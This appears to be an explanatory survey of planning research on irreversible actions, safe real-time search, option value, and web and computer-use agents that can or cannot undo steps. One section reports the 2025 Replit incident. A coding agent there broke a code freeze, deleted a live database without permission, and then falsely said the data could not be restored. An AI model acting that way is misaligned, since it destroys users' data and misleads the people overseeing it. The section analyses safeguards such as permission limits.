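Finding a reverse plan is simpler when the plan must work in every state. Chrpa and colleagues prove that such a plan can involve only the facts that the original action requires. If a step needed another fact, such as a free space at C, there would be a state where that fact was false and the step was impossible. If a step changed another fact, the plan could not restore it in every case. The planner can therefore ignore all other facts and search a much smaller graph. For the drive from A to B, it needs only the truck's location and the roads, not the packages. If even this smaller graph contains no way back, the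 action is irreversible in every state.

*Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) turns this case into a logic program that guesses a reverse plan and then checks it. For short reverse plans the problem is NP-complete, as is finding a short plan. Actions that can be reversed in this way are common in the standard test problems. Chrpa and colleagues mention loading and unloading a truck, moving blocks and turning the faces of a Rubik's cube.

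Whether an action is reversible is harder to settle when its outcome depends on chance. Med and colleagues call an action *weakly* reversible if the agent might get back to where it started from every outcome, and *strongly* reversible if it is certain to. Suppose a robot puts a cup on a high shelf, and the cup may land on the shelf or fall unbroken to the floor. If picking the cup up from the floor sometimes breaks it, putting it on the shelf is only weakly reversible. If picking it up sometimes fails but the robot can keep trying, the action is strongly reversible, provided that an attempt eventually works. Testing for weak reversibility is PSPACE-complete, as in the case without chance, but testing for strong reversibility is *EXPTIME-complete*, so every correct method takes exponential time on some inputs.

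These results describe worst cases, and tests can still work well on ordinary problems. Daum and colleagues translated the test into a form of planning that handles many possible states together instead of one at a time. They found that existing planners often did this effectively, both on problems from the international planning competition and on a model of cloud computing. *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations* applies the idea in software for administrators of cloud systems. The software warns them before an irreversible operation and, where an undo is possible, uses a planner to find the steps.

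All these tests check a model, so they can miss anything the model leaves out, such as the footprints in the wet paint. A test can also be too strict for the agent's purpose. For example, it would classify breaking an egg as irreversible, but a cook has to break eggs to make an omelette.

### Keeping a way to safety when time is short

A planner with an accurate model and enough time doesn't need a separate test for dead ends. It can search until it has a complete plan, and if each action has one definite outcome, following that plan never leads to a dead end. But a moving vehicle can't always wait for a complete plan. *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) studies planners that must choose each action within a fixed time, usually while the agent is still carrying out the previous one.

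They prove that a time limit can prevent a planner from using its model to avoid a dead end. Suppose a planner can examine $k$ states before it has to choose between two branches. Each branch begins with $k + 1$ states that look equally good by every estimate the planner uses. Beyond them, one branch leads to the only goal and the other to a dead end. The planner can't tell the branches apart in time, so no algorithm can be sure of avoiding the dead end in every environment of this kind. This is the problem of the two doors again, except that the planner lacks time instead of information.

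In practice, some states are known to be safe. A car that is standing still, for example, cannot crash into a wall. Cserna and colleagues ask the user to supply a rule that recognises such states. Their algorithm, SafeRTS, then takes the agent forward only if it has found a route from there to a safe state. It works as follows:

1. Starting from the agent's current state, the planner searches towards the goal, examining ten states to begin with.
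2. It takes the most promising state it has reached but not yet examined and searches from there for a safe state. An estimate of the distance to safety guides this search, which may examine as many states as the search in step 1.
3. If it finds a safe state, it marks every state on the route as having a way to safety and resets the allowance to ten. If it doesn't, it doubles the allowance. It repeats steps 1 to 3 until time runs out.
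4. It passes the marks backwards, because a state from which the agent can reach a marked state has a way to safety too.
5. It looks for the most promising path towards the goal that includes a marked state, and the agent follows this path only as far as the last marked state.
6. If there is no such path, the agent stays where it is, if it can, and the planner continues searching.

After each round, the planner also corrects its estimates of the distance to the goal, so that the agent does not get stuck revisiting the same states.

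A car on a straight track shows what the second search achieves. Suppose the car can change its speed by one unit per step, and a speed of 3 means that it moves three squares. If it accelerates from 3 to 4, it moves four squares, and braking as hard as possible then takes another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so it needs ten free squares ahead. If a wall is nine squares away, a planner that considers only distance to the goal would favour accelerating, even though a crash would then be certain. SafeRTS would find no way to stop after accelerating, so it would choose another action.

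Cserna and colleagues tested the method in two simulated worlds. One was a racetrack much like this example, with three maps and 25 starting positions on each. The car was safe only when it was standing still. The other was a 50-by-50 grid where the agent had to cross moving traffic. About one cell in ten was a bunker that obstacles could not enter, and the agent was safe only there. The team ran 100 random versions of this grid.

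LSS-LRTA*, an established method with no safety check, often crashed, especially when it had little time to compute. Even when it could examine 1,000 states per action, it did not keep the agent safe. Adding a passive check, which used safe states only if the ordinary search happened to find them, helped but was still not reliable. A cautious method that first searched everything within ten steps was much safer than LSS-LRTA*, but it made the car drive slowly. SafeRTS never failed in these tests, and it drove faster than both of the simpler safe methods. In traffic, it reached the goal almost as quickly as a planner that computed an optimal plan before moving. That planner was included only for comparison, because in real use the obstacles would have moved while it was still computing.

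Cserna and colleagues also prove that the agent always stays safe and eventually reaches the goal, but only under several assumptions. The number of states must be finite, the start and the goal must be safe, the goal must be reachable from every safe state, the agent must be able to wait in any safe state, and the estimates of the distance to the goal must never be too high. The traffic world broke some of these assumptions, since the agent did not always start in a bunker. The proof also covers a slightly different rule for choosing where to go than the one used in the published tests, so the perfect record in those tests is an experimental result that the proof does not guarantee.

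*Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Gall and Ruml, 2019) presents RTFS, a method that wastes less planning time than SafeRTS. SafeRTS alternates between searching for the goal and searching for safety, so it may work on proving that a nearby state is safe when it would soon have examined states further along the same path. A proof for one of those later states is shorter and also covers every earlier state on the path. RTFS therefore finishes its search towards the goal before it looks for ways to safety.

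To compare the two, Cserna, Gall and Ruml designed a simulated flight called Airspace. The higher the agent flies, the faster it goes, but every level above the lowest two contains obstacles. They measured how often a state at each height had a way down to safety, and how many steps it took:

| Height | States with a way to safety | Average steps to safety |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 4 |
| 8 | 80% | 11 |
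| 13 | 51% | 20 |
| 19 | 6% | 32 |

RTFS flew faster on average than SafeRTS. In the traffic world neither method was clearly better, and on the racetrack SafeRTS reached the goal sooner when thinking time was short or moderate. No method hit a dead end in any test, so the tests compared only speed. Airspace is also a mild test of safety, because its designers made sure that an agent fails only after several bad decisions.

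One version of RTFS spent 10% of its planning time looking for the goal and 90% looking for ways to safety. Together with a slightly greedier search for the goal, this doubled its average speed in Airspace. The setting helped there because the fast levels are far from safety, and an agent can use them only if it has time to find the long path down. Cserna, Gall and Ruml do not recommend the setting for general use.

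Both methods need a user who can say which states are safe. Faber and colleagues suggest that reversibility tests could remove some of this work, because an agent can always return to its earlier state after a reversible action. If an environment has very few safe states, no method of this kind works well, because the agent rarely finds a move it can tell is safe.

### Waiting for information before an irreversible step

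SafeRTS keeps a way to safety open because the planner has not finished searching its model. An agent can also have reason to keep its options open when its model lacks a fact it needs, since more searching would not reveal that fact.

In 1974, economists studied irreversible choices in two papers. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area now or preserve it while people learn more about its value. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Henry studied the same kind of choice in general terms. All three found that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when better information is on its way, which economists now call *option value*. Even someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about average results should therefore demand more from an irreversible step than from one they can take back.

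Suppose an agent can delete some old data and save 10 units of storage costs. There is a 5% chance that somebody still needs the data, in which case deleting it loses something worth 100. Deleting now is worth, on average,

$$10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 5$$

That is better than keeping the data for ever, which is worth 0. But suppose the agent can wait a day and will then know whether anyone needs the data. The extra day of storage reduces the saving from 10 to 9. With probability 95% nobody needs the data and the agent deletes it, and otherwise the agent keeps it and saves nothing. Waiting is therefore worth

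$$0.95 \times 9 + 0.05 \times 0 = 8.55$$

Waiting gains 3.55 units, even though it makes storage more expensive. The whole gain comes from the new information. If the agent waited a day, learned nothing and then deleted the data, the result would be worth 9 − 5 = 4, which is 1 unit less than deleting at once. The information adds 4.55 units, which more than makes up for that loss.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the information is imperfect. Suppose that when somebody needs the data, the agent finds out within the day only 80% of the time. It then keeps the data in 4% of cases and deletes it in 96%, including 1% in which deleting was a mistake. That is worth 0.96 × 9 − 0.01 × 100 = 7.64 units, still well above 5. But if the chance that anyone needs the data is below about 1.1%, the agent should delete it at once, because the risk of loss is too small to justify waiting a day.

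The gain also depends on the deletion being irreversible. If the agent could restore the data whenever somebody asked for it, for a total loss of 12 units, deleting now would be worth 10 − 0.05 × 12 = 9.4, and the agent would have no reason to wait.

Planning lets an agent recognise, before the deletion, that an observation is coming and could change the decision. An agent that only spends the day thinking harder about the same facts gains nothing from the delay. To use the observation, the agent needs a branching plan in which it waits, finds out, and then decides whether to delete. A planner that considers only fixed sequences compares deleting now (5), deleting tomorrow (4) and never deleting (0), and deletes at once. Henry describes the same mistake in human decisions, where people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages take irreversible steps too readily.

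Thinking can replace waiting only if the answer already follows from what the agent knows. Suppose it has a complete list of the company's reports and the data each one uses. It could settle the question today by checking the list, and would save the full 10 units whenever nobody needs the data. That is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 units, minus the effort of checking, so checking beats waiting a day as long as that effort is less than 0.95 units.

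## How do software agents handle steps they cannot undo?

Most actions on websites and computers are harmless, such as opening a product page, but a few are final, such as pressing "Place order". An agent that explores by trial and error therefore needs a way to undo its failed attempts. It can usually undo them on a test site but often can't on a live one.

### Search that relies on a reset

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes a web agent that explores several routes through a site before committing to one. A language model proposes up to five actions for the current page. The agent tries them on the site, and a model scores each resulting page 1 if the task looks complete, 0.5 if the agent seems to be on the way, and 0 if it has failed. A page's rating is the average of 20 sampled scores. The agent then continues from the best-rated page,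 even if that page is on another branch. After examining up to 20 pages, it goes to the best one it has found.

To switch branches, the agent has to return to an earlier page. The browser's back button can lose typed text and the scroll position, so the software resets the site and repeats the actions that led to that page. This works because the test sites are copies that researchers run themselves.

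The search raised the success rate of an agent using the language model GPT-4o from 18.9% to 26.4% on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, a set of test sites where agents need to understand images. On the 812 tasks of WebArena, a similar test based mainly on text, the rate rose from 15.0% to 19.2%. On a sample of 200 tasks, the success rate increased with the amount of search, from 24.5% without search to 32.0% when the agent could examine 5 pages and 37.0% when it could examine 20.

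The same method can do damage on a live site, where going back does not delete earlier orders as a reset does on a test site. Suppose the agent has to order the cheaper of two ink cartridges, and the shop shows the delivery charge only after the order. The agent orders the first cartridge, notes the total, goes back and orders the second. If the first was cheaper, the agent returns to that branch by repeating the steps. This places the first order again, so the customer has bought three cartridges.

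More search also means more chances to make such a mistake, because the agent tries many actions that its final route doesn't need.

Koh and colleagues discuss steps that an agent can't undo, such as placing an order. They suggest blocking destructive actions with a classifier or with rules that forbid certain pages. But an agent that can never place an order can't complete a task that asks for one. They also suggest running the search in a learned model of the site instead of on the site itself.

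### Predicting the result before acting

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, tried this second approach. Their system, WebDreamer, uses a language model to predict what each action would do. It repeats the following loop:

1. A language model proposes several actions for the current page and then removes the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, a model describes in a few sentences how the page would change. To look further ahead, it imagines a next action on the predicted page and describes the result of that too.
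3. A model scores each imagined outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the system averages several scores.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest score, looks at the real page, and starts again.

In one example, an agent looking for a disk in an online shop simulates clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into the search box. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so the agent takes only that action on the real page. The agent looks at the real page after every action, so a wrong prediction does not carry over into the next round.

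Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with an agent that acts directly and, where they could, with tree search. All three used GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks each completed.

| Method | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting directly | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| WebDreamer | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Tree search | 26.2 | not possible | not possible |

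The last two tests use real websites, which researchers can't reset. The gain on Mind2Web-Live is only five tasks, which could be chance. Another table in the paper gives WebDreamer 23.2% on VisualWebArena. On that benchmark's shopping tasks, WebDreamer took 179 seconds on average, compared with 88 for acting directly and 786 for tree search.

The simulation seems to matter. When Gu and colleagues removed it and had the model score the proposed actions directly, most of the gain disappeared.

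But WebDreamer's score measures only progress towards the goal, so it gives no extra weight to actions that can't be undone. Suppose the model predicts that a button opens an order summary, but the button places the order. If that prediction gets the highest score, the agent buys the item. A more cautious agent would require stronger evidence before pressing that button than before opening a menu.

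### How far ahead the predictions hold

Looking several steps ahead is harder because each prediction builds on the previous one. If each prediction is right 86% of the time and any error makes the later ones wrong, a five-step forecast is entirely right only 47% of the time ($0.86^5 \approx 0.47$), and a ten-step forecast 22% of the time.

The 86% figure comes from *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which showed three language models a page and an action and asked them to pick the true next page from two options. The models were right 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The calculation may be too optimistic, because picking from two options is easier than predicting a page without any options. It may also be too pessimistic, because many errors concern details that don't affect the decision. In a second test, with only 40 tasks, the models had to write out a whole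 procedure. Only 50% to 65% of their plans matched the instructions in a tutorial, but 85% to 95% did when the models were given the relevant tutorial to read.

WebDreamer worked best when it predicted one step ahead. At two and three steps it still did better than acting directly, but the advantage shrank. Gu and colleagues found that the model generated convenient next actions that would not have been available on the predicted page, so every route began to look fairly good. R-WoM, a system by Mei and colleagues, gives the predicting model tutorials. In their tests, WebDreamer got worse beyond two steps and R-WoM beyond three. On 87 desktop tasks with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R-WoM completed 38.5%, compared with 31.2% for WebDreamer and 28.5% for the agent alone.

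Later work casts doubt on how much of that gain came from prediction. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the tutorials from that of the predictions on 360 desktop tasks. Using Qwen3-VL-32B with up to 50 steps per task, the agent completed 44.9% of the tasks alone and 51.7% with a tutorial. When it also proposed three actions at each step and a judge (the same model with a different prompt) chose among them, it completed 57.4%. With R-WoM-style predicted outcomes added, it completed between 51.5% and 54.0%.

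Nguyen and colleagues then gave the judge perfect predictions by saving the virtual machine's state, carrying out each proposed action, taking a screenshot and restoring the machine. Even with real screenshots from three steps ahead, the agent completed 58.0% of tasks, barely more than without them. The main problem was that the judge often failed to recognise whether a screenshot showed progress or a finished task. Looking ahead did help in runs without tutorials.

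These experiments counted completed tasks on machines that the researchers could restore. They did not measure how often predicting an action's effects stops an agent from doing permanent damage. Preventing such damage could justify the effort of predicting even if the success rate stays the same. There is little other evidence on whether agents can anticipate what their actions will do. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 benchmarks for agents that use computers or robots and found that only five explicitly test this.

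Comparing many options can make prediction errors more harmful. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how a planner can exploit mistakes in its model, giving high value to plans that would fail in reality. If an agent compares 20 predicted outcomes and one looks excellent only because the prediction is wrong, the agent will choose that one.

Better short-term predictions don't always lead to better plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a model in a simple navigation task. On long routes, with 50 steps allowed, the version with the least accurate one-step predictions succeeded 54% of the time, while the other two succeeded 12% and 20% of the time. This is a single toy task, very different from using a website, but the result is a reason to test a model on the decisions it will support.

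Live sites also have other users. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models on the board game Diplomacy and on a prediction market. Errors built up over several steps, especially when the models were not told what the other participants did. Similarly, an agent that plans to book the last seat on a flight may find that someone else has bought it.

Newer models learn from much more data. In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than a million recorded sequences of actions on real websites and report that it can simulate over 30 steps. They also report that agents chose actions better with its predictions than with those of GPT-5, although in that test the model predicted only the next page. In *Computer-Using World Model*, Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a similar model for Microsoft Office. It first describes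 in words what an action would change and then draws the next screen, so an agent can compare actions before changing the document.

A correct prediction of the next screen can still miss important changes, because the screen doesn't show all of the computer's state, which includes files, the clipboard and running programs. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) points out that a saved and an unsaved file may differ on screen by a single character in the title bar. Xiao and colleagues removed from their training data any action that produced no visible change, because such cases often come from slow or failed page loads. This filter is sensible, but it may also remove actions that change something only on the server.

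Finally, predictions help only if the agent uses them. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) let agents choose between acting and simulating. Many rarely simulated even when it would have helped, and more capable models were more reluctant to do so. When agents did simulate, they often considered only one possible future or overrode the result with their own confident reasoning.

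### Making the step reversible

An agent needs less foresight if its mistakes can be undone. The earlier section described formal tests for whether an action is reversible. Engineers can also change the system to make more actions reversible.

The simplest way to handle such a step is to make a *backup*, a copy of the data, before the agent takes the step. The backup should be kept where the agent can't delete it, and someone should already have checked that it can be restored. Restoring it loses whatever people have added since it was made.

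A *dry run* reports what a command would do without doing it. For example, a clean-up tool might list the files it would delete. The list comes from the program that will do the work, not from a language model's prediction, so it is usually accurate if nothing changes before the real run.

A *staged change* takes effect only after a separate confirmation. Many databases support this with transactions:

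```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2015-01-01';
-- the database reports 41,200 rows deleted; about 300 expected
ROLLBACK;
```

The agent sees the real result of the deletion, notices that the number is far too high, and cancels the deletion. If the number had been right, the agent would have written `COMMIT` instead, making the deletion permanent.

A *compensating action*, such as cancelling an order, makes up for a step that has already taken effect. It rarely restores the earlier state exactly. The shop may keep a cancellation fee, and people may read a mistaken email before the correction arrives.

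An agent needs to know what it did before it can undo anything. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) describes a system that records each action with a unique number, a time and a status of "incomplete" or "complete", and keeps a graph of which steps depend on which. If a step fails, the system uses the graph to find the later steps that relied on it, and rolls back or replans only those.

### A web agent that treats some clicks as final

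*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) is a tree-search agent for websites that can undo actions. It distinguishes *safe* actions, which change only temporary things such as the scroll position or an open menu, from *destructive* ones, which change stored data.

Before acting, the agent uses the page to guess whether an action could be destructive. It treats clicking most buttons and pressing Enter as possibly destructive, but not clicking links or buttons labelled "back", "search" or "refresh". After acting, it checks the request the browser sent. A GET request normally only fetches data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something on the server. Only about 37% of the actions the first check flagged turned out to be destructive. This makes the agent overcautious, but a false alarm only delays a harmless action.

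The agent tries safe actions before destructive ones. After it takes a destructive action, it discards all earlier pages from its search and starts a new search from the current page, since the earlier pages may no longer match the site.

To undo safe actions, the agent goes directly to the nearest *checkpoint*, a page with its own address that looks the same after a refresh, and repeats only the few actions needed from there instead of resetting the site. It does this in a second browser tab and compares each page with the one it saw before. If something differs, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab as it was. But the second tab sends requests to the same server, so an order or deletion made there still takes effect.

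WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena tasks with GPT-4o, compared with the 19.2% that Koh and colleagues reported for their system. The two systems differ in many ways, so Dihan and colleagues also tested their changes by adding them one at a time on 155 tasks. Each version in the table includes the changes above it.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One proposed action at a time | 47.7% |
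| Several varied proposals, with impossible actions removed | 54.8% |
| Plain tree search | 51.6% |
| Handling of destructive actions, and checkpoints | 51.6% |
| Rule for choosing which action to try next | 58.7% |
| Trial run in a second tab | 60.0% |

With plain tree search, the agent did slightly worse, completing five fewer tasks. Recognising destructive actions raised the overall success rate only once the agent also had a rule for when to take them. The trial run in a second tab added only two completed tasks, which could be chance. About 40% of the tasks the agent completed on the full test required it to go back at least once.

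WebArena checks whether the agent completed its task, so these numbers don't measure how much damage WebOperator would avoid on a live site. The check on the browser's request also comes too late to prevent damage. If a site deletes a record when someone clicks an ordinary link, the agent may treat the click as safe both before and after making it.

### Planning with room to replan

Some steps have to be final, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket. A planner can still arrange the other steps so that a failure leaves good options. Daneshi and colleagues call this planning to allow for replanning. They suggest that the planner avoid dead ends and work out in advance the conditions under which a plan can recover.

 

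The order of steps can make a large difference. Suppose a trip needs a non-refundable flight that costs 400 units and a hotel room that can be cancelled for free. The hotel has a 20% chance of being full, in which case the trip is off. If the agent books the flight first, it loses 0.2 × 400 = 80 units on average. If it books the hotel first, it loses nothing, because it buys the flight only once it has a room, and it can cancel the room if the flight is sold out.

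Daneshi and colleagues built a demonstration for travel booking. A conventional planner decides what to book, and a language-model agent makes each booking. The agent also knows the budget, which the planner's model leaves out. After each booking, a monitoring program checks the result and responds to three kinds of failure:

- If the agent books nothing, it tries again.
- If it books a different item from the one in the plan, for example because the planned hotel is too expensive, the system accepts the booking as a fact and plans the remaining steps around it.
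- If the times don't fit together, the system removes the last booking, keeps the others and makes a new plan.

Each response has a weakness on a live site. If a booking went through but the confirmation got lost, trying again books the item twice. A log like SAFEFLOW's would help only if the agent could also check the booking with the airline or hotel. Removing a booking from the plan doesn't cancel it, so the agent also needs a compensating action. If the early bookings use up too much of the budget, the system may have to undo several of them, a case Daneshi and colleagues leave to future work. They demonstrate that the approach can work but report no success rates.

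### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit and posting publicly about his progress. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but on the ninth day it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

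Afterwards, the agent wrote that database queries had come back empty and that it had panicked and run a command without permission. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried Replit's rollback function and it worked.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing their code.

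Planning might have prevented the deletion, but only with an accurate model. If the agent had predicted the loss of all the records, it would have had a clear reason to stop. But if it believed the database was already empty, it would have predicted no loss unless it first checked, for instance by counting the records in another way. It would also have had to follow its plan, and it had already failed to follow a direct instruction.

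An undo function restored the deleted data, but Lemkin almost did not use it because the agent had told him it would not work. People therefore need to be able to find and test the undo function without relying on the agent that made the mistake.

A permission limit would have been the most reliable protection. If the agent had been able to change only a development copy, its command could not have reached the live records, whatever it believed or intended. The limit would have to cover every route to the live database, including access through any passwords stored in the application's code. A person would then have to approve changes to the live database, but this would delay only the few commands that can destroy real data.

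## When does planning save time, and when does it waste it?

Even harmless, reversible actions take time, and so does planning. A simulated step is often much faster than a real one, so an agent can test many routes in its model in the time it would take to follow one. But the world keeps changing while the agent plans, so even a good plan can come too late.

Real trials would be far too slow for the Mars rover Perseverance. Comparing two orderings of a day's tasks by trying them out would take two days, and the rover would begin the second day in a different place with a different battery charge. The onboard planner can simulate both orderings in a moment, starting from the same state each time.

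Simulation can be slower than acting, though. The web agent WebDreamer took about twice as long on shopping tasks as an agent that acted directly, because a real page usually loads sooner than a language model can describe it.

### Planning time plus execution time

An agent in a hurry should minimise the total time until it reaches its goal:

$$T_{\text{total}} = T_{\text{planning}} + T_{\text{execution}}$$

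Suppose an agent's default route takes 60 minutes. The agent finds a 45-minute route after five minutes of planning, and a 40-minute route after another 20 minutes.

| Planning | Route | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 45 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 25 minutes | 40 minutes | 65 minutes |

The first five minutes of planning save 15 minutes of travel, but the next 20 save only five more. The agent that plans for all 25 minutes therefore finds the shortest route but arrives five minutes later than if it had not planned at all.

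The result depends on how fast the agent travels. At a tenth of the speed, the routes would take 600, 450 and 400 minutes, and the totals with planning would be 600, 455 and 425, so the longest planning would give the shortest total. *Learning in Real-Time Search* (2011) compares planning time with travel time using a *planning speed*, the number of states an agent can examine in the time it takes to travel one unit of distance. In one of its examples, the planning speed is 10,000 states per foot, so examining 30,000 more states saves time only if it shortens the route by more than three feet.

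These totals assume that the agent stands still while it plans. If the 45-minute and 40-minute routes share their first 20 minutes, the agent can set off after five minutes, finish planning on the way, and take the shorter route when the two split. It then arrives after 5 + 40 = 45 minutes.

### A search that takes its own time into account

Most search methods don't account for the time the search itself takes. The standard method, A\*, extends the partial route with the lowest estimated total length, which is the length so far plus an estimate of the length remaining. If the estimates are never too high, A\* finds a shortest route, but the search can take a very long time. A greedy method called Speedy search extends whichever partial route seems to have the fewest steps left. It usually finds a route quickly, but the route may be long.

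Burns, Ruml and Do (2013), in *Heuristic Search When Time Matters*, describe a method called Bugsy that minimises the sum. For each partial route $n$, it estimates the total time that the agent would still need if it completed and followed that route:

$$T(n) = f(n) + d(n) \cdot \text{delay} \cdot t_{\text{exp}}$$

Here $f(n)$ is the estimated travel time of the whole route, and the other term is the estimated search time. In that term, $d(n)$ is the number of steps still to plan, and $t_{\text{exp}}$ is the time to examine one state. The delay is the average number of states examined between one step of a route and the next, which is large because the search keeps switching between routes. Bugsy measures the delay and $t_{\text{exp}}$ during the search, always continues with the partial route that has the lowest $T(n)$, and stops when that route is complete. It leaves out the search time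 already used, which is the same for every route.

Suppose examining a state takes 0.12 seconds and the delay is 10. A motorway route would take 45 minutes to drive and has 250 steps left to plan, which would take 250 × 10 × 0.12 = 300 seconds, or 5 minutes, of search. A route through back streets would take 40 minutes to drive, but it has 1,250 steps left, which would take 25 minutes of search. A\* would continue with the back streets because it compares only the driving times, while Bugsy adds the search time and would continue with the motorway, which takes 50 minutes in total instead of 65.

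The full formula gives each term a weight. If routes are compared by fuel instead of time, the user sets how many seconds of search one litre is worth.

Burns and colleagues tested the methods on two puzzles, on large grids with random obstacles, and in a simulated platform game in which the agent jumps through a maze. Methods that took search time into account did better than A\* and Speedy search for a wide range of weights. In a video of one pathfinding problem, the A\* agent is still standing at the start when the Bugsy agent reaches the goal. The Speedy agent sets off almost at once, but its route is so roundabout that it arrives about 30 seconds after the A\* agent.

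*Weighted A\**, a simpler method, often did as well as Bugsy or better. It multiplies the estimate of the remaining cost by a number above 1, which makes the search greedier. Burns and colleagues tried eight such numbers on practice problems and kept the one with the best average result. Bugsy did better on one of the puzzles and in the platform game, but the researchers recommend tuned weighted A\* to anyone who has practice problems similar to the real ones.

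Bugsy did poorly on a map from the video game *Dragon Age: Origins*, where it never outperformed A\* or Speedy search. On 25 routes studied more closely, it examined about as many states as Speedy search but took longer because it also had to compute and sort its estimates. The routes were so easy to find that this small amount of extra work mattered.

### Planning only the surroundings

Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, describes another way to reduce the total time spent on planning and execution. In *agent-centered search*, the agent plans only in the part of the world near its current state, acts, and then plans again from its new state. This is useful when the agent's information is incomplete. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a building with ten doors, any of which may be locked. A complete plan might have to cover up to $2^{10}$ = 1,024 combinations.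 If the robot goes to the first door and checks it, it halves that number before planning further.

LSS-LRTA\*, which has no safety check and often crashed in the tests of SafeRTS, is an agent-centered search that Koenig later developed with Sun. The planner searches outwards from the agent until it has examined a fixed number of states, and the agent heads for the most promising state at the edge of the searched area. As in SafeRTS, the planner then corrects its estimates of the distance to the goal. Without these corrections, an agent in a cul-de-sac that points towards the goal would keep returning to the closed end.

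The agent can also plan its next move while it carries out the current one. The duration of each move then limits the time for planning the next, according to *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution*. The agent rarely stands still, but it can't be sure of following the best route because it sets off before the search has confirmed one.

Moving early did not save much time in the tests by Burns and colleagues. In the platform game, LSS-LRTA\* planned each move during the previous one, so the agent began to move almost immediately, but it then followed a poor route for a long time. Its total times were almost as long as those of A\*, and Bugsy was much faster than both. Burns and colleagues also cite a 2012 comparison by Hernández, Koenig and others on known grid maps, in which the best method of this kind took about as long in total as A\*.

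In these tests the agents had complete maps, so they had little to gain from stopping to look. *Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains* (2013) tested agents in a world where the outcome of an action depends on chance. An agent that acts between searches sees which outcome occurred and can ignore the others. This reduced search time, but only slightly in deep searches, partly because the test world was small.

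### The taxi or the train

A deadline changes the problem, because arriving one minute late can be as bad as not arriving at all. Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution*, give the example of an agent that has to reach terminal C of an airport within 30 minutes. It has two unfinished plans:

- The train leaves in 6 minutes and takes 22. With probability 80% it stops next to the terminal. Otherwise the agent also needs a 10-minute bus ride and arrives too late. Working out the rest of this plan takes 8 minutes.
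- Calling a taxi takes 2 minutes and the ride takes 20. Paying takes either 1 minute or 10, with equal probability, and if it takes 10, the agent is late. Working out the rest of this plan takes either 4 minutes or 8, also with equal probability.

Suppose the agent must finish a plan before it sets off. It cannot take the train, because the train leaves after 6 minutes and the plan takes 8. The taxi works only if the agent calls it within 7 minutes and payment is quick. Planning must therefore take 4 minutes and find the quick way to pay, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

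If the agent may set off with an unfinished plan, it can do much better. It works on the taxi plan for 4 minutes. If that is enough to complete the plan and payment is quick, it calls the taxi. Otherwise it boards the train and works out the rest of that plan on the way. Its chance of arriving in time is

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.85$$

Most of the improvement comes from allowing the agent to set off early. An agent that ignored the taxi and boarded the train would have a 0.8 chance of success. The 4 minutes of planning add another 0.05 without delaying the agent, because the train doesn't leave until minute 6. If the agent had only 25 minutes, no complete plan could be ready in time, but calling the taxi at once would still succeed half the time.

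The agent risks committing to the wrong plan by setting off early. Once it is on the train, it no longer has time to go back for a taxi, and in 15% of cases it finds out on the way that it also needs the bus. Trains run in both directions, but the deadline makes the journey irreversible in practice.

To decide when to set off, Elboher and colleagues treat the planner as a set of separate searches, one for each unfinished plan. For each search $i$, the model contains the first actions of the plan, which are already known, and a probability distribution for the search time still needed. It also contains a distribution for the latest time at which the unknown rest of the plan can start:

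$$D_i = X_i - R_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the deadline and $R_i$ is the duration of the rest of the plan. For the taxi, the rest of the plan is the payment, so $D_i$ is either 30 − 1 = 29 or 30 − 10 = 20. Calling the taxi and riding in it take 22 minutes, so the plan can work only if the payment takes 1 minute and the agent calls by minute 7.

In each unit of time, the agent chooses which search to run and whether to start an action. Starting an action ends every search whose plan begins with a different action. The agent aims to maximise its probability of completing a plan in time. In the model, the world is predictable, so the only uncertainty is how long each search will take and how long the plan it finds will be.

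Elboher and colleagues prove that if each $D_i$ is known, some optimal policy is *lazy*, meaning that the agent starts every action as late as it can. Waiting keeps the other plans available while the searches continue, so the agent gains nothing by, for example, boarding the train early.

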